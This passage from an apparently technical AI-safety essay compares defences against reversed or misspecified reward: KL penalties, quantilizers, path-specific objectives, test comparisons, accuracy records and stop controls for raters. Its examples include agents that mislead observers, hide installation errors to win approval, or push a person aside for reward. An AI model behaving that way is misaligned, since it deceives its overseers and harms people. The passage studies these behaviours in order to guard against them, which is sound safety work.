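A KL penalty sets a similar limit. As the section on documented cases showed, the best model under the penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z. Because Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's texts, it can't be smaller than exp(lowest r ÷ β). No text can therefore become more than

exp( (highest r − lowest r) ÷ β )

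times as likely as it was at the start. Reversing the reward leaves its range unchanged, so the same limit holds after a sign error, provided the penalty keeps the right sign.

For a linear belief score, which runs from 0 to 1, a β of 0.43 limits the increase to about tenfold, as a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does. A β of 0.1 allows an increase of about 22,000-fold, which is no protection for most purposes. The log score has no lowest value, so the increase is unlimited unless the score is cut off at a minimum.

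The quantilizer can get more benefit than a KL penalty for the same risk. In the five-move example, a robot with a linear score, a KL penalty and a β of 0.5 misleads the observer 40% of the time after a sign error, as does the quantilizer with q = 0.5. With the correct sign, the quantilizer always makes the clear move, while the robot with the KL penalty makes it 81% of the time and still misleads the observer 8% of the time. This agrees with Taylor's result, reported by MIRI, that quantilization is optimal among strategies with the same limit on risk.

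The 2019 run shows how loose a KL penalty can be in practice. If the starting model writes a certain kind of text with probability p, a model that writes only that kind has a divergence of at least −ln p from it. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 in the happy-text task, which allows a model to write only a kind of text that the starting model produced once in 22,000 attempts. A model trained on books probably wrote explicit passages more often than that.

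Matching the quantilizer's guarantee would require a much tighter limit. To keep a kind of text that starts at 1% from rising above 10%, the divergence would have to stay below about 0.14, a seventieth of its value in the happy-text task. Training would then have little room to make the text happier.

The formula also describes the best possible model, so a partly trained one may not fit it. In their test with product reviews, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their trained models and the best possible ones after two million continuations.

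### Removing the incentive to change beliefs

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing an agent's incentive to influence *delicate* parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. These are parts that are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate with bad results. They would rather an agent have no incentive to manipulate people's preferences than have an incentive to encourage the "right" ones.

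One design calculates the agent's reward as if a delicate part of the environment had developed the way it would have after some default action. The agent can still change that part, but the change doesn't affect its reward.

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The agent they propose calculates its reward with the person fixed in place. The short path is then worth nothing, so it takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes that into account and uses the short path.

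If an engineer treated the observer's beliefs as delicate in the five-move example, the program would fix P(A) at 0.33 for every move. Sign errors, target errors and a reversed observer model would then have no effect on the robot's choice. But the robot would also have no reason to prefer a to w, so the method defeats the purpose of a belief objective. The argument for using it is also weaker here because the correct belief about the robot's goal is easy to specify.

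The method fits better when people's beliefs affect the reward but informing them isn't the purpose. Suppose half of an assistant's reward for installing software comes from an automatic test of whether the software works, and half from a rater's approval. Fixing the rater's belief makes the approval half constant, so the assistant gains nothing by hiding errors but can still earn a reward by installing the software correctly. If approval is the only reward, fixing the belief makes the whole reward constant, and the assistant can't learn from it.

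Removing a system's incentive to influence people doesn't stop it from influencing them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who gradually become more interested in whatever they see. Their method slowed the change in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Some change remained, though, and even random recommendations changed users' preferences. A robot with no reason to influence beliefs might similarly mislead someone when it reaches around an obstacle.

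The calculation can also be difficult. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone generally can't show how the delicate part would have developed after the default action. Designers need to use a simulator, make further assumptions, or simply freeze that part at its current value.

A related design prevents an agent from learning plans that are rewarded only later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2025 study led by Farquhar, in which language-model agents learned only from short-term outcomes and approval of their actions. This avoided forms of cheating that take several steps, including one in a programming task. In the installation example, such training wouldn't reward an assistant for switching off error messages now to get a better rating at the end. It would do little about a robot arm with a sign error, because the arm is rewarded at every moment of its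 movement for misleading people.

### Checks before and during training

Scale AI, which supplied the raters for the 2019 experiments, tested them by mixing into their ordinary work comparisons on which several trusted raters had already agreed. It removed people who did badly. Engineers could give the same comparisons to a reward model before using it to train a language model. If the reward model usually gave its lowest score to the text that the trusted raters had agreed was best, the engineers would know it was reversed.

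The equivalent test for a robot is to score one movement known to be clear and others known to mislead. The table applies several versions of a linear objective to the five-move example.

| Objective in the program | Score for a | Score for b | Score for c | Does a score highest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Sign error | −0.75 | −0.13 | −0.13 | No |
| Target B | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.07 | No |
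| Target C | 0.125 | 0.07 | 0.80 | No |
| Reversed observer model | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | No |
| Sign error and reversed observer model | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.23 | Yes |

A test that compared only a and b would miss the target error in the fourth row, so engineers need a misleading example for every false goal. The last row passes because its two errors cancel. To find them, engineers have to test the observer model separately, for instance by checking whether it predicts what real people guess.

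When the reward is approval, the test examples have to include failures that look like successes. A reward for favourable beliefs ranks a real success above an obvious failure, so comparing only those two would not reveal the target error. Testers need to plant a hidden failure and check that it scores lower than the same failure left visible.

These tests don't cover the optimizer, which may be written for an objective with the opposite sign. A short trial of the complete program can reveal this mismatch. A planner given the five moves should choose a, so one run is enough to check. Short trials are less reliable for trained agents. Strouse and colleagues' agent learned to take the longer, misleading route in only about half of its runs, and some language models got better at mathematics when researchers rewarded wrong answers.

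Ziegler and colleagues recommend collecting human choices in batches instead of continuously. Researchers would train the reward model on one batch, freeze it while they train the language model, and then collect the next batch. They suggest this to simplify the software and quality control, but the pause between batches also gives people a chance to read the output before training continues.

During training, engineers can track observers' performance separately from the reward. Ziegler and colleagues had such a measure in runs where they collected choices throughout training. Some questions offered raters two texts from the original model and two from the model in training, so their answers showed which model they preferred. In a reversed run, the share of choices for the model in training would fall while the programmed reward rose. If the 2019 run collected these answers, an automatic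 alarm triggered by that fall could have woken someone up.

For a belief objective, the record should show how often observers guess correctly. Suppose they are right 80% of the time with a correct robot and 20% with a reversed one. An alarm that goes off when five or fewer of ten guesses are right would miss the reversed robot less than 1% of the time and stop a correct robot about 3% of the time. An error that affects only one movement in twenty would lower accuracy from 80% to 77%, and engineers would need about 1,400 guesses to detect it reliably. They could find it much sooner by keeping separate records for each arm and each goal.

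The record also needs its own source for the true goal. If the program stores the wrong bottle as the true goal and the record uses that same value, it counts a misled observer as correct. A sensor that identifies the bottle in the robot's hand would avoid this problem.

A stop control for raters, like the cord that Ziegler and colleagues suggest, needs protection against false alarms. If raters press the button by mistake on one question in a thousand, a rule that stops training after a single press would stop 63% of runs within 1,000 questions. Requiring three presses within 100 questions lowers the chance of a false stop to about 0.02% per 100 questions. In a run like the one in 2019, if half of the raters pressed the button, the third press would come after about six questions.

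This design works only if raters can see the harm and the company acts on their warnings. OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

### Designs compared by fault

The entries for the distractor and the switch assume that the sign error reverses the whole objective.

| Design | Negated score | Wrong target | Reversed observer model | Approval in place of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
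| Harmless distractor (W) | The agent does something harmless instead | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Switch (X · U) | No effect on behaviour | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Score that treats all bad beliefs alike | No gain from a false belief over ignorance | No protection | No protection | Hiding failures still pays, but less |
| Mutual information | The agent reveals nothing | No target to get wrong, but consistent lies earn full reward | No observer model to reverse | Doesn't use approval |
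| Quantilizer | Harm at most 1/q times the base rate | Same limit | Same limit | Same limit |
| KL penalty with the right sign | Best model raises no output's probability by more than exp(reward range ÷ β) | Same limit | Same limit | Same limit |
| Path-specific objective | No incentive to mislead or to inform | Same | Same | No gain from hiding failures, but needs another source of reward |
| Scoring known examples | Detects it | Detects it if every false goal has an example | Detects it unless another error cancels it | Detects it if the examples include hidden failures |
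| Separate record of accuracy | Detects it | Detects it if the truth comes from a separate source | Detects it if the observers are real people | Detects it if someone else checks the work |
| Stop control for raters | Works if raters can see the harm | Works only if they learn the truth | Works only if they learn the truth | Fails when the work looks good |
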